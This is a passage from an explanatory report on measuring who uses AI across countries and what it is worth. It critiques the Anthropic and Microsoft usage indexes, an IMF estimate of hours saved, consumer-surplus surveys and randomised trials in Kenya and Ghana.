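| Country | AI User Share, first half of 2025 | AUI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 4.57 |
| New Zealand | 37.6% | 4.05 |
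| Australia | 34.5% | 4.10 |
| Israel | 33.9% | 7.00 |
| United States | 26.3% | 3.62 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 3.73 |
| India | 14.2% | 0.27 |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 0.36 |

Israel ranked first in Anthropic's data but twelfth in Microsoft's. The comparison between the United States and India matters more for judging who shares in AI's benefits. Americans were less than twice as likely as Indians to use AI, by Microsoft's estimate, but used Claude 13 times as much per person. Indians who use AI may use it less often or prefer other products, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Microsoft's device factor may also make its estimate of the gap too small.

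In January 2026, critics raised several objections to drawing conclusions about global inequality from the AUI. The most basic is that the index covers only one company's consumer product. A student in Lagos who uses ChatGPT every day adds nothing to Nigeria's AUI. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the index leaves out what Misra and colleagues believe is the world's largest AI market, with an estimated 195 million users.

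Small countries can also have extreme values. The critics pointed to the Seychelles, which has roughly 85,000 people of working age. Anthropic calculates the index from a sample of about a million conversations, and the Seychelles' proportional share of that sample would be only about two dozen. A few busy offices could produce ten times that many, which would give the country an AUI of 10. Microsoft avoids this problem by not publishing separate estimates for countries with fewer than two million people, though some get a regional average instead.

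The link with income also weakens among countries at similar income levels, because much of the overall relationship comes from the difference between rich and poor countries. In Microsoft's data for the first half of 2025, Jordan's AI User Share was 25 per cent and Ukraine's was 9 per cent, though Ukrainians were slightly richer on average. Jordan's share was close to that of the United States, which had 19 times its GDP per person. Income is therefore a poor guide to how widely AI could be used in an individual country.

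The last objection is that a Gini coefficient, when used to judge whether countries are converging, can stay the same while some countries gain on others. Suppose that use per person in four countries is 1, 3, 6 and 10. It then triples in the lowest country, stays the same in the middle two and rises by 60 per cent in the highest, giving 3, 3, 6 and 16. The Gini is 0.375 both before and after, although the lowest country has gone from a tenth of the highest country's use to almost a fifth. Growth rates for each country would therefore be more informative.

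These are good reasons not to treat the AUI as a measure of AI use in general, but they do not show that use is evenly spread. Anthropic's later data give little sign that it is. The March 2026 edition reported that Claude use had become slightly more concentrated in the 20 countries that used it most for their size. The January edition found that people in poorer countries were more likely to use Claude for coursework, while those in richer countries were more likely to use it for personal matters.

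### Other counts

OpenAI, which has a larger user base than Anthropic, reported more optimistic results. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025 when about 700 million people were using the product each week, reported that adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Microsoft, by contrast, put the North's growth at about double the South's. The companies looked at different products and periods, and they also measured speed differently. OpenAI compared growth rates, while Microsoft compared gains in percentage points.

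OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, more than any country except the United States. That is about a tenth of India's working-age population. Ranking countries by total users places populous countries high on the list even if most of their people have never used ChatGPT.

The World Bank has instead estimated adoption from visits to AI websites, a method Yan Liu and He Wang used in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* in 2024. It doesn't depend on data from an AI company, but it misses people who use apps and counts visits rather than people. Because it measures visits per internet user, it also leaves out everyone who is offline. As Misra and colleagues point out, it put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can make a large difference in a very small country. According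 to Ata, in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, the Bank has more recently ranked the United Arab Emirates in the top ten for ChatGPT adoption, while Microsoft's list puts it first.

The Bank's researchers updated the study in 2025 and estimated that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Microsoft's table lists AI use at 55 per cent of internet users in Burundi and 46 per cent in Malawi, both low-income countries. Microsoft counts many products besides ChatGPT, but that can hardly explain a more than 60-fold difference. For the poorest countries, estimates based on web traffic are more believable than those based on a regional average, even if they miss many phone users.

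Representative surveys provide a better check because they can include people regardless of which device or product they use. In the United States, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 28.3 per cent. The survey counts occasional users, and people who agree to take an online survey may be more likely to use AI. Even so, Microsoft may be missing a large share of American users.

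Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks people in every member country the same questions. In 2025, it found that 48.4 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 in Denmark had used generative AI, compared with 19.9 per cent in Italy. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 were 28.7 per cent for Denmark and 27.8 per cent for Italy, a gap of 0.9 points instead of 28.5. Blending with the global average would shrink the gap in this way if few people in either country shared their data. Misra and colleagues do not list sharing rates by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is the reason.

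The surveys suggest that Microsoft's figures are too low in at least some rich countries, while the device floor probably makes them too high in some poor ones. If so, the real gap between North and South is wider than 12.6 points. A survey that asked the same questions in rich and poor countries could settle this, but most of the countries with the weakest estimates don't have one.

### Access and intensity

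Even a perfect count of users would leave out how much they use AI and what they get from it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 earlier technologies, from steamships to the internet, had spread over the past two centuries. They separated how long a technology took to reach a country from how intensively people used it once it was there. The delay between rich and poor countries getting new technologies had shrunk over time, but the gap in intensity had grown. They estimated that these two patterns together explained about 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

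AI could follow the same course faster, since a chatbot can reach most countries on the day it is released. Suppose half of working-age people use AI in each of two countries. In one, the average user asks a free chatbot five questions a week. In the other, the average user asks 100 and also runs an AI agent overnight. Counting users would make the two countries look equal, though the second uses AI at least 20 times as much per person.

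Intensity of use can also change much faster than the number of users. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate of the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent, an increase of less than a fifth. Over roughly the same period, the number of code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, rose from 83,000 a month to 2.3 million. Coding is only one use of AI, and Microsoft doesn't report how much of this increase came from the North and how much from the South. But if most of it came from rich countries, very little of it would be visible in the gap between the two regions' shares of users.

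Some counts of AI users include people who barely use AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says more than 1.2 billion people have used AI tools, but the AI User Share for the first half of 2025 implies only about 800 million current users of working age. The larger figure probably includes many people who tried a chatbot and then stopped.

Paid and free users also count equally, although paid plans generally offer stronger models and higher usage limits. A family at the poverty line in India would spend 18 per cent of its budget on ChatGPT Plus, so its members are likely to use a free version or nothing. A count of users could therefore show access rising among both rich and poor people while the gap in what their AI can do keeps growing.

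The quality of a model's answers depends on the language used. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between English and Japanese accuracy fell from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Microsoft believes such improvements helped raise AI use by 34 per cent in Japan and 43 per cent in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. The timing is consistent with this, but South Korea's government was also promoting AI, and new features attracted users there. Speakers of languages with less text online may still get worse answers, which a count of users does not measure.

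Shared phones can make a count of AI users too low. If a mother, her three children and a neighbour all use a chatbot on one phone, telemetry may record a single user. An agricultural adviser who reads a chatbot's answers aloud to 50 farmers also counts as one user, though all 50 may benefit. People in rich countries are more likely to be counted more than once, because someone with a laptop, a phone and a work computer can appear as several users. A survey could deal with both problems by asking people whether they had received help from an AI system in the past week, how often, and on whose device.

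## Putting a money value on AI use

Economists have tried to put a money value on AI use by pricing the working time it saves and by asking people how much they would want to be paid to give it up. Estimates based on saved time suggest that rich countries gain far more than poor ones, even in proportion to their income. Surveys about older digital products such as Facebook suggest the opposite.

### Pricing the hours that AI saves

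Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), use the same samples of about a million Claude conversations that produce Anthropic's usage index. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a work task from a US government list of occupations. Fan and Nguyen then calculate what they call the labour cost equivalent, which is roughly what employers would have had to pay people for the time that AI saved:

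Labour cost equivalent = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

They add this up over every task and country, using each country's own wages. Their worked example is a common task, modifying existing software, in one week of February 2026:

- The task made up 4.276 per cent of conversations. If people have 800 million AI conversations a week, that is 34.2 million.
- It would take 3.54 hours without AI and takes 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours per conversation and 110.8 million hours in all.
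- At the average US wage for computer and mathematical jobs, $50.89 an hour, those hours are worth $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

For all tasks in the 86 countries with suitable wage data, the total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of those countries' GDP. Very little of it is outside rich countries.

| Countries | Labour cost equivalent as a share of GDP | Share of the total |
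|---|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% | 96% |
| Middle-income | about 0.6% | 4%, together with low-income |
| Low-income | 0.1% | |

In a country with a GDP of $50,000 per person, 4.2 per cent of GDP is $2,100 per person. In a country with a GDP of $800 per person, 0.1 per cent is 80 cents. These sums are the cost of the time saved, and that time may not turn into income.

The figure of 800 million conversations is a rough guess. Anthropic doesn't publish its user numbers, so Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users of Claude's website. They assume that half of these people use it on any given day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million a week. They then assume that Claude has 25 per cent of the market for professional use, which brings the total for all chatbots to 800 million. (By web traffic, Claude has only 3 to 4 per cent of all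 chatbot use.) With fewer conversations and a larger market share for Claude, the estimated value falls to $1.6 trillion, and with the opposite assumptions it rises to $6.1 trillion. The paper's appendix gives this range around a central estimate of $2.9 trillion. Scaled to the headline figure of $2.7 trillion, the range would be about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.

The growth of the total is even less certain than its size. Fan and Nguyen report that it rose from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion six months later. But they estimated the earlier number of conversations from visits to Claude's website, which nearly doubled over that period, and assumed that Claude's market share stayed the same. If many people had simply switched from ChatGPT to Claude, the calculation would still show a large increase in the world's gains from AI.

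### Hours saved, according to Claude

Claude read the conversations and estimated, rather than measured, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation with actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. That is a respectable result, since the developers knew the code and Claude saw only a short description. But Claude tended to overestimate, particularly on short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also found that Claude's estimates correlate with developers' actual times, according to early results published by Anthropic (2026). These correlations show that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but they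 would be just as high if every estimate were double the true time.

Claude's estimates also leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation, which may be one reason they are higher than the savings found in controlled trials. Anthropic's typical estimate is a time saving of about 80 per cent per task, whereas the trials it cites found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and in some cases AI made the work slower. The trials' use of older AI models could also explain part of the difference. If AI saved 26 per cent of the time in the software example, the saving would be 0.92 hours instead of 3.24, and the annual value would drop from $293 billion to $83 billion.

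Fan and Nguyen test how much errors in the hours could change the total, and find that it stays between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion. But their test uses confidence intervals that mostly reflect the number of conversations for each task, so it would not detect a tendency to overestimate the hours for every task.

A bigger problem for comparisons between countries is that the paper assumes the same time saving per task everywhere. A Tanzanian who gets a worse answer in Swahili, or uses a weaker free model over a slow connection, counts as saving as much time as an American with a paid plan. Savings vary a lot even among similar people. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that AI made assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster for seven of its own technical staff.

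### Missing countries

Like Anthropic's usage index, the paper leaves out China, whose GDP is about $19 trillion. If China's labour cost equivalent were 0.6 per cent of GDP, as in other middle-income countries, it would be about $115 billion, more than the combined total for all the middle- and low-income countries in the sample. High-income countries' share of the overall total would then fall from 96 to 92 per cent. If China instead gained as much relative to GDP as high-income countries do, their share would fall to 74 per cent.

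Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which have some of the largest numbers of extremely poor people, are also missing. Anthropic publishes a country's tasks only if the sample includes at least 200 conversations from that country.

### The AI concentration index

Fan and Nguyen also ask whether the saved hours belong to well-paid or badly paid occupations. They rank nine groups of occupations in each country by wage and calculate an AI concentration index:

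ACI = (2/μ) Σ gₛ (Rₛ − ½) eₛ

Each occupational group s has a share g of all hours saved and a share e of employment. R is the group's wage rank, measured at the middle of the group, from 0 for the lowest paid to 1 for the highest. The term μ is the sum of g × e over all groups. The index has a maximum of 1, and a positive value means the saved time is mostly in better-paid work.

The index is 0.49 in the United States, where professionals make up 23 per cent of workers but account for 84 per cent of the hours saved. It is 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 per cent of workers are professionals. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in developing countries nearly all the gains go to "a small professional enclave".

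Most of the gap between the two countries' indexes has little to do with how they use AI. If one occupational group accounts for every hour saved in a country, the formula reduces to 2R − 1, which depends only on that group's size and place in the wage ranking. If all American AI use were in the professions, the US index would be 0.53, barely higher than it is now. Tanzania's index is much higher because so few Tanzanians have professional jobs. The scarcity of those jobs is a good reason to expect AI to help few Tanzanians at work, but it was already known from labour statistics.

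The formula also wrongly counts each occupation's size twice, because it multiplies g by employment when g is already a total for the whole group. Fan and Nguyen write that the index is zero when the saved hours are proportional to employment, but with their American employment figures the formula would give 0.11. The standard concentration index for grouped data, 2 Σ gₛ (Rₛ − ½), gives zero in that case and 0.44 for the United States.

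### How much concentration the privacy rules could create

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic withholds a task from a country's data if too few conversations there involve it. In the country data, 29.4 per cent of conversations have no task listed, compared with 2.7 per cent in the worldwide data.

Withholding rare tasks removes the most data from countries with small samples. Anthropic (2026) found more than 3,000 different tasks in Claude conversations. The most common, fixing software errors, made up 6 per cent of conversations, and the top ten together made up 24 per cent. Suppose a country has 500 conversations with the same mix, and Anthropic withholds any task with fewer than 15. It would publish fixing software errors, which has 30 conversations, but withhold the next nine tasks, which have about ten each, and nearly all the rest. The country would then appear to use AI only for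 programming, which is professional work.

This probably happens often. Of the 81 countries with data for all three dates, 20 had all their recorded use in one occupational group on each date.

The effect on the index depends on the country. In the United States, removing everything outside the professions would add only 0.04. The effect could be quite different in a poor country with few professionals, as in this invented case.

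| | Farm workers | Service workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| True share of hours saved | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Share after the privacy rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The privacy rule raises this country's index from 0.65 to 0.95 with Fan and Nguyen's formula, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 with the standard formula. The rule could therefore create almost a third of the measured concentration, mainly because the paper's formula gives so much weight to small amounts of use in large occupations. Professionals do account for most of the use in this example, as they probably do in most poor countries. But the difference between Kenya's index of 0.78 and Tanzania's 0.98 could come entirely from the number of conversations in each sample.

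Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Fan and Nguyen find that the index fell faster in countries where English is an official language, and suggest that AI models contain more knowledge of those countries' laws and institutions. The difference is about 0.004 over three months, far smaller than the possible error from withheld tasks.

The privacy rule also lowers poor countries' share of the total, because Fan and Nguyen divide the world's conversations among countries in proportion to the conversations whose task is known. Suppose a small country has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 have a known task, and a large one has 100,000, of which 80,000 do. The small country has 1 per cent of the conversations but gets only 0.25 per cent of the hours. The figure of 0.1 per cent of GDP for low-income countries may therefore be several times too low, although four times that figure would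 still be only a tenth of the high-income one.

Finally, some of the users counted as professionals are probably students. The task list describes what workers do, so a conversation about homework can be classified as "assist students with coursework", which is a teacher's task. Claude estimates that this saves 2.52 hours, and Fan and Nguyen value that time at professional pay even if the user is a teenager who could never have hired a tutor.

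Such use is especially common in poor countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers up to 250 users of Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot in each of 227 countries and territories in 2024. Schooling was the main use in two thirds of them and was more common in poorer countries, while leisure use was more common in richer ones. Daepp and Slaughter sorted conversations into a few broad purposes instead of thousands of tasks, so small samples were less of a problem. Their results suggest that many of AI's early users in poor countries were learning rather than doing highly paid work.

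### What an hour is worth

Even with perfect data on the hours AI saves, each group's share of the total benefit would depend on how those hours are valued. Suppose AI saves one hour for a worker who earns $40 an hour and one hour for a worker who earns $1 an hour in a country with a price level of 0.35.

| Valuation | First worker's hour | Second worker's hour | Second worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
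| Market wages | $40 | $1 | 2.4% |
| Wages at PPP | $40 | $2.86 | 6.7% |
| Every hour counts equally | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |

Market wages show how much employers could save, and PPP-adjusted wages show what the two workers could buy with an extra hour's pay. If the workers instead spend the hour with their children, there is no obvious reason to value the first worker's time at 40 times the second's.

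The IMF paper values saved hours at market wages, so high-income countries' 96 per cent share of the total partly reflects their higher wages. If an average saved hour were worth eight times as much there as elsewhere, those countries would have 75 per cent of the saved hours, which is still far more than their share of the world's workers.

The percentages of GDP are less sensitive to this choice. Low wages reduce a country's labour cost equivalent, but they usually go with a low GDP, so the two largely cancel out. The gap between 4.2 and 0.1 per cent therefore mostly reflects how many hours AI saves per person, along with the missing data. This gap is better evidence that poor countries are gaining less from AI at work than the 96 per cent figure is.

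### Asking people what they would give up

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay. If someone values a chatbot at $30 a month, her surplus is $30 on a free plan and $10 on a $20 plan. In principle, consumer surplus can include the value of using a chatbot to understand a medical diagnosis or practise a language, which wages can't measure.

In Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, three economists proposed measuring this surplus through large online experiments. Each participant gets one offer, such as $20 to go without a product for a month, and accepts or refuses. Different people get different amounts at random, so the share who refuse each amount shows how many users value the product more than that. The median value is the amount that half of users would refuse. The mean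 is the area under the whole curve:

Mean value = ∫ (share of users who refuse p dollars) dp

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, used this method with almost 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. Of those offered $5, 81 per cent refused, as did 24 per cent of those offered $100. The median value was $31 a month overall and ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway.

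Researchers told participants that an offer to pay them to leave Facebook might be real, so that they would answer seriously. They selected 379 people to leave and paid the 113 who deactivated their accounts. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offer was real as when it was hypothetical.

For nine other products, including Google Search, WhatsApp and YouTube, participants instead picked the best and worst of three options, which showed how much they valued each product relative to Facebook. The total value of all ten products came to $2.52 trillion a year, about 6 per cent of the 13 countries' GDP. Just over half of that value was in the United States.

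Poorer users gained more relative to their income. Within countries, people in poor neighbourhoods valued Facebook at about as many dollars as people in rich ones. Across countries, the value of the ten products as a share of GDP per person was 2.1 percentage points lower for each additional $10,000 of GDP per person. According to Collis, a country with 1 per cent more GDP per person has valuations about 0.68 per cent higher, so users in a country ten times as rich would value the products at nearly five times as many dollars, but only about half as much relative to income.

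This is weaker evidence about the world's poor than it may seem. The 13 countries are mostly rich, the poorest is Mexico, and everyone in the study was already on Facebook. If each country counts equally instead of in proportion to its Facebook users, the slope of the relationship between countries falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Norwegians valued Facebook at about five times what Romanians did, which is close to the ratio of the two countries' incomes. Five of the eight researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study.

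### Estimates for generative AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for between $1 and $500. Asking about all tools at once was sensible, since someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and might accept very little money. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since added a third survey.

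| Survey | Mean value per user per month | Median value per user per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below March | | $183 billion |

The total grew between March and July 2026 only because there were more users.

A small share of users accounts for much of this value. In March 2026, 12 per cent refused to give up AI for $500. If each is counted at $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean, or almost half. If each had instead required $2,000, the mean would be about $304 and the total about $420 billion. Half of users would give up AI for about $11 or less. Multiplying that median by the number of users gives a total of only $16 billion.

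A total should be calculated from the mean, but the 13-country study used medians, so its $2.52 trillion is not comparable with the AI estimates. The AI offers were also hypothetical. Real stakes raised valuations of Facebook, so the AI estimates may be too low, but nobody has shown that real stakes have the same effect on valuations of AI.

In the American survey, valuations were only weakly related to income, and the relationship was not statistically significant once the economists accounted for how much people used AI. So among Americans who use AI, those with low incomes may gain more relative to what they earn. The survey excluded people who had never used AI, and its results can't be applied to Tanzania.

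The American surplus also cannot simply be added to the IMF's figure. Almost half the people surveyed used AI for their jobs, so the amounts they named already include some of the time it saves them at work.

### Payment asked and payment offered

Economists can ask how much people would pay for a product or how much they would need to receive to give it up. The two amounts often differ widely, and both depend on income.

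*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, shows how to get people to say honestly what they would pay. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models. If their bid for a randomly chosen model was at least as high as its hidden cost price, they could subscribe at that price. A higher bid didn't raise the price, so participants had no reason to lie. But even a truthful bid can't exceed what a person has. A woman at the poverty line with $32 a month can't offer $100 for a chatbot, even if it taught her children to read.

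People in rich countries may also offer to pay little for AI. heise online's *Survey* reports that 13 per cent of respondents in Germany paid for an AI application, spending an average of 20 euros a month, and about half refused to pay. This is partly because free versions are good enough for many people, so the figures don't show what they would pay if they had no free option.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the payment people would ask for to give up AI tools, because users already have them. A person's budget doesn't limit how much they can ask for, but their income still affects the answer. An offer of $20 would add 63 per cent to the monthly budget of the woman on $32, and half a per cent to that of an American on $4,000. She might accept it while the American refused, even if the chatbot did much more for her. The dollar amounts would then make her gain look smaller than the American's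 because she needs the money more.

Dividing each valuation by income partly corrects for this, but the income has to be the user's own. The 13-country comparison instead divides users' valuations by their country's GDP per person. In a poor country where mainly richer people are online, this exaggerates the gain relative to users' incomes. If users earn three times GDP per person and value a product at 2 per cent of their own income, the calculation gives 6 per cent.

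### Why the two methods can disagree

The IMF paper and the 13-country study seem to contradict each other about who gains more relative to income, but they cover different countries and products, and put a money value on different things. Both patterns could appear even for a single product, because surplus studies usually describe the product's users, while the labour cost equivalent is a total for the whole country. The following figures are invented.

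| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income per person | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Share of people who use AI | 50% | 2% |
| Annual value to each user | $1,000 | $50 |
| Value to each user, relative to average income | 2% | 5% |
| Value per person in the whole country | $500 | $1 |
| Value as a share of national income | 1% | 0.1% |

Relative to average income, users in the poor country gain two and a half times as much as users in the rich one, but the poor country as a whole gains only a tenth as much as the rich one. An AI company could accurately cite the first comparison as evidence that its product reduces inequality, even though 98 per cent of people in the poor country don't use it.

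The estimated value also depends on what people use a product for. Facebook and YouTube are mostly for leisure, so people can enjoy them whatever their job. AI saves the most paid time for people who work at a computer, and few people in poor countries do. A labour cost equivalent for YouTube would probably be close to zero everywhere, and the surplus measured for accounting software would be small among farmers.

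If AI spread to half the people in the poor country and each user still valued it at $50, the gain would be 2.5 per cent of national income, more than in the rich country. But the first 2 per cent of people to use it probably include those with the most to gain, such as students and programmers, and later users may value it much less.

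## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Saved hours and consumer surplus indicate what AI is worth to its users. Whether AI has reduced poverty also depends on how people would have lived without it, which no survey records. Researchers estimate this by giving an AI tool to some people at random, comparing places or workers that AI affects to different degrees, or modelling an economy with and without AI.

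### Trials in poorer countries

When researchers use a lottery to decide which half of a large enough group gets an AI tool, the two halves would on average have fared equally well without it. Any later difference between them is therefore an estimate of the tool's effect.

A trial in Kenya tested whether AI advice helps small businesses earn more. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers recruited 640 owners in trades such as food, farming and car washing. From May to November 2023, half could consult a WhatsApp adviser running on OpenAI's GPT-4, while the others had a standard business guide. Four in five had never used generative AI.

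On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well may have gained just over 15 per cent, while those whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 per cent worse than similar owners without the adviser. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they followed. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions that didn't suit their business. It also says stronger owners got the chatbot to give more tailored advice, which is hard to reconcile with the trial's finding that the advice was similar.

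The adviser may have made a difference even though the trial found no average effect. If strong and weak businesses were equally common, a 15 per cent gain and a 10 per cent loss would average out to a gain of 2.5 per cent, which the trial was too small to detect. If profits vary between owners by about as much as the average profit, a simple comparison of 320 owners with 320 others has a margin of error of about 16 per cent. Detecting a gain of 2.5 per cent would then take around 12,800 owners in each group, or fewer if the analysis allowed for each owner's earlier profits. The separate results for strong and weak businesses come from even smaller groups, so the exact size of those effects is uncertain.

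If those results are roughly right, the average would be a bad guide to who benefits. Suppose one owner lives on $10.00 a day and another on $3.20, and their living standards change by the same percentages as their profits. The first owner's income rises to $11.50 a day and the second's falls to $2.88. Average income rises by 9 per cent, even though the second owner has fallen into extreme poverty.

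A trial across 40 Kenyan facilities tested PROMPTS, a text-message service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Women with access to it learned more and sought care more often. The trial measured the effect of the whole service, which also sends unprompted messages, so it does not show how much of the effect came from AI. Because the trial randomised clusters of women rather than individuals, its precision depends more on the number of facilities than on the number of women.

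In Ghana, researchers tested Rori, an AI tutor that teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. Pupils used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, or about 35 hours in total, and their scores rose by nearly as much as in a normal year of learning. Unless the comparison group spent the same extra time on mathematics, some of the gain may have come from the added practice rather than from AI. Giving that group a workbook to use for the same 35 hours would separate the two effects.

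The health and education results are encouraging, but they are not gains in income. A girl who learns more mathematics at 12 may earn more at 25, long after the researchers have stopped collecting data.

### What trials leave out

A trial can overstate AI's benefits if businesses that get AI take customers from those that don't. Suppose two bakeries in a town each sell 100 loaves a day, and only one gets an AI adviser. The adviser improves its marketing and its sales rise to 110, but all ten extra loaves go to customers of the other bakery, which now sells 90. The trial would show the bakery with AI selling 22 per cent more than the one without, although the town buys no more bread than before.

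Prices can also change once many people use a tool. If an AI system helps a few hundred farmers grow 10 per cent more maize, their revenue rises by about 10 per cent. If it helps every farmer in the region, the price might fall by 15 per cent, and farmers' revenue would drop by 6.5 per cent. People who buy maize would gain from the lower price, but a trial that included only farmers would not measure that gain.

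The most serious problem is that a trial compares people with and without a tool in a world that already has AI, so it misses effects that AI has on both groups. The World Bank reports that on one major online freelance platform, the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies have found no effect on outsourcing, or even an increase. Suppose a translator in Nairobi would earn $100 a week in a world without AI. Because her foreign clients now use AI, she earns $70, or $80 if she has an AI tool too. A trial of the tool would find a gain of 14 per cent, even though she earns 20 per cent less with the tool than she would if AI didn't exist.

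Trials also leave out people whom a tool never reaches. A trial that recruits at health facilities doesn't measure the effect on women who live too far away to visit one, so its results can't simply be multiplied by the number of mothers in the country. Results also become outdated quickly. Owners who consulted a newer model than GPT-4 might get better advice, though that would not necessarily help them choose which parts to follow.

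### The gains in the World Development Report

The World Bank calls the gains from AI in developing countries "already visible". Many of them are in public services and, according to the World Bank's summary of the report, come largely from predictive AI, which forecasts the weather or classifies images, rather than from chatbots. But most of the report's examples measure how accurate or fast a tool is:

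- Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers. Its effect on harvests would depend on whether farmers could treat the disease.
- Cough Against TB, developed in India, correctly flagged nine in ten people with tuberculosis from the sound of their cough. They still need a test and treatment, and the figure doesn't show how many healthy people the app also flagged.
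- In Bangladesh, AI imaging raised the number of patients whom clinics screened each day for diabetic eye disease by nearly 40 per cent. As with the eye screening in India, any benefit depends on follow-up treatment.

Evidence about final outcomes is rare even in health, where researchers routinely run trials. By the World Bank's count, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

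The report also lists productivity gains of 6 to 88 per cent from studies of particular tasks. The 88 per cent figure comes from a survey that asked programmers how productive they felt, not from a trial. Nearly all these studies concern office work. But almost 90 per cent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in businesses with fewer than ten people, mostly in farming, shops and hospitality.

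The World Bank's report includes cases where AI tools failed. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used phone data to choose who should receive cash identified poor households less accurately than older methods. A government that adopted it could have spent the same money and reached fewer poor people. The World Bank makes a good case that AI tools can help people in poor countries, but its report does not estimate how many people are better off or by how much.

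### Comparing the more and less exposed

Researchers can't withhold AI from a whole country, but they can compare places, industries or occupations that differ in their exposure to it, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do or assist with. The usual method subtracts one change from another:

Estimated effect = change among the more exposed − change among the less exposed

Suppose incomes rise by 10 per cent in a city with many call centres and by 5 per cent in a farming district. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimated AI effect of 5 percentage points. If incomes in the city were already growing 3 points faster before AI arrived, the estimate falls to 2 points. If AI also made medicines cheaper in both places, the subtraction removes that benefit from the estimate.

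Earlier trends make AI's effect hard to isolate in developing countries. According to the World Bank, the share of workers in the sectors most exposed to AI rose between 2012 and 2023, while the share in the least exposed sectors fell. Most of that shift happened before ChatGPT was released, as people left farming for services. Anyone who looked only at the years after its release could easily credit AI with creating those jobs.

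Job advertisements allow a more careful comparison because researchers can follow them month by month. In data from 84 economies between 2021 and 2025, advertisements for work that AI can replace fell in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. The effect elsewhere was much smaller and not statistically significant, although in South Asia monthly listings for the most exposed and replaceable office jobs fell by about 20 per cent. But online advertisements cover very little of the work that poor people do, and more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves.

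Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, apply the same approach to whole industries. Their working paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares growth between 2022 and 2023 in 16 industries across 56 economies. They take each industry's exposure from American data, and each country's readiness from an IMF index of AI preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Leaving out a control for each industry's initial size, they estimate:

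Growth = β × (industry's exposure × country's preparedness) + country effect + industry effect

The country effect absorbs anything that speeds up or slows down a whole economy, such as a drought. With those influences removed, exposed industries did especially well in well-prepared countries. If one country was a standard deviation better prepared than another, the growth gap between its most and least exposed industries was about two percentage points wider.

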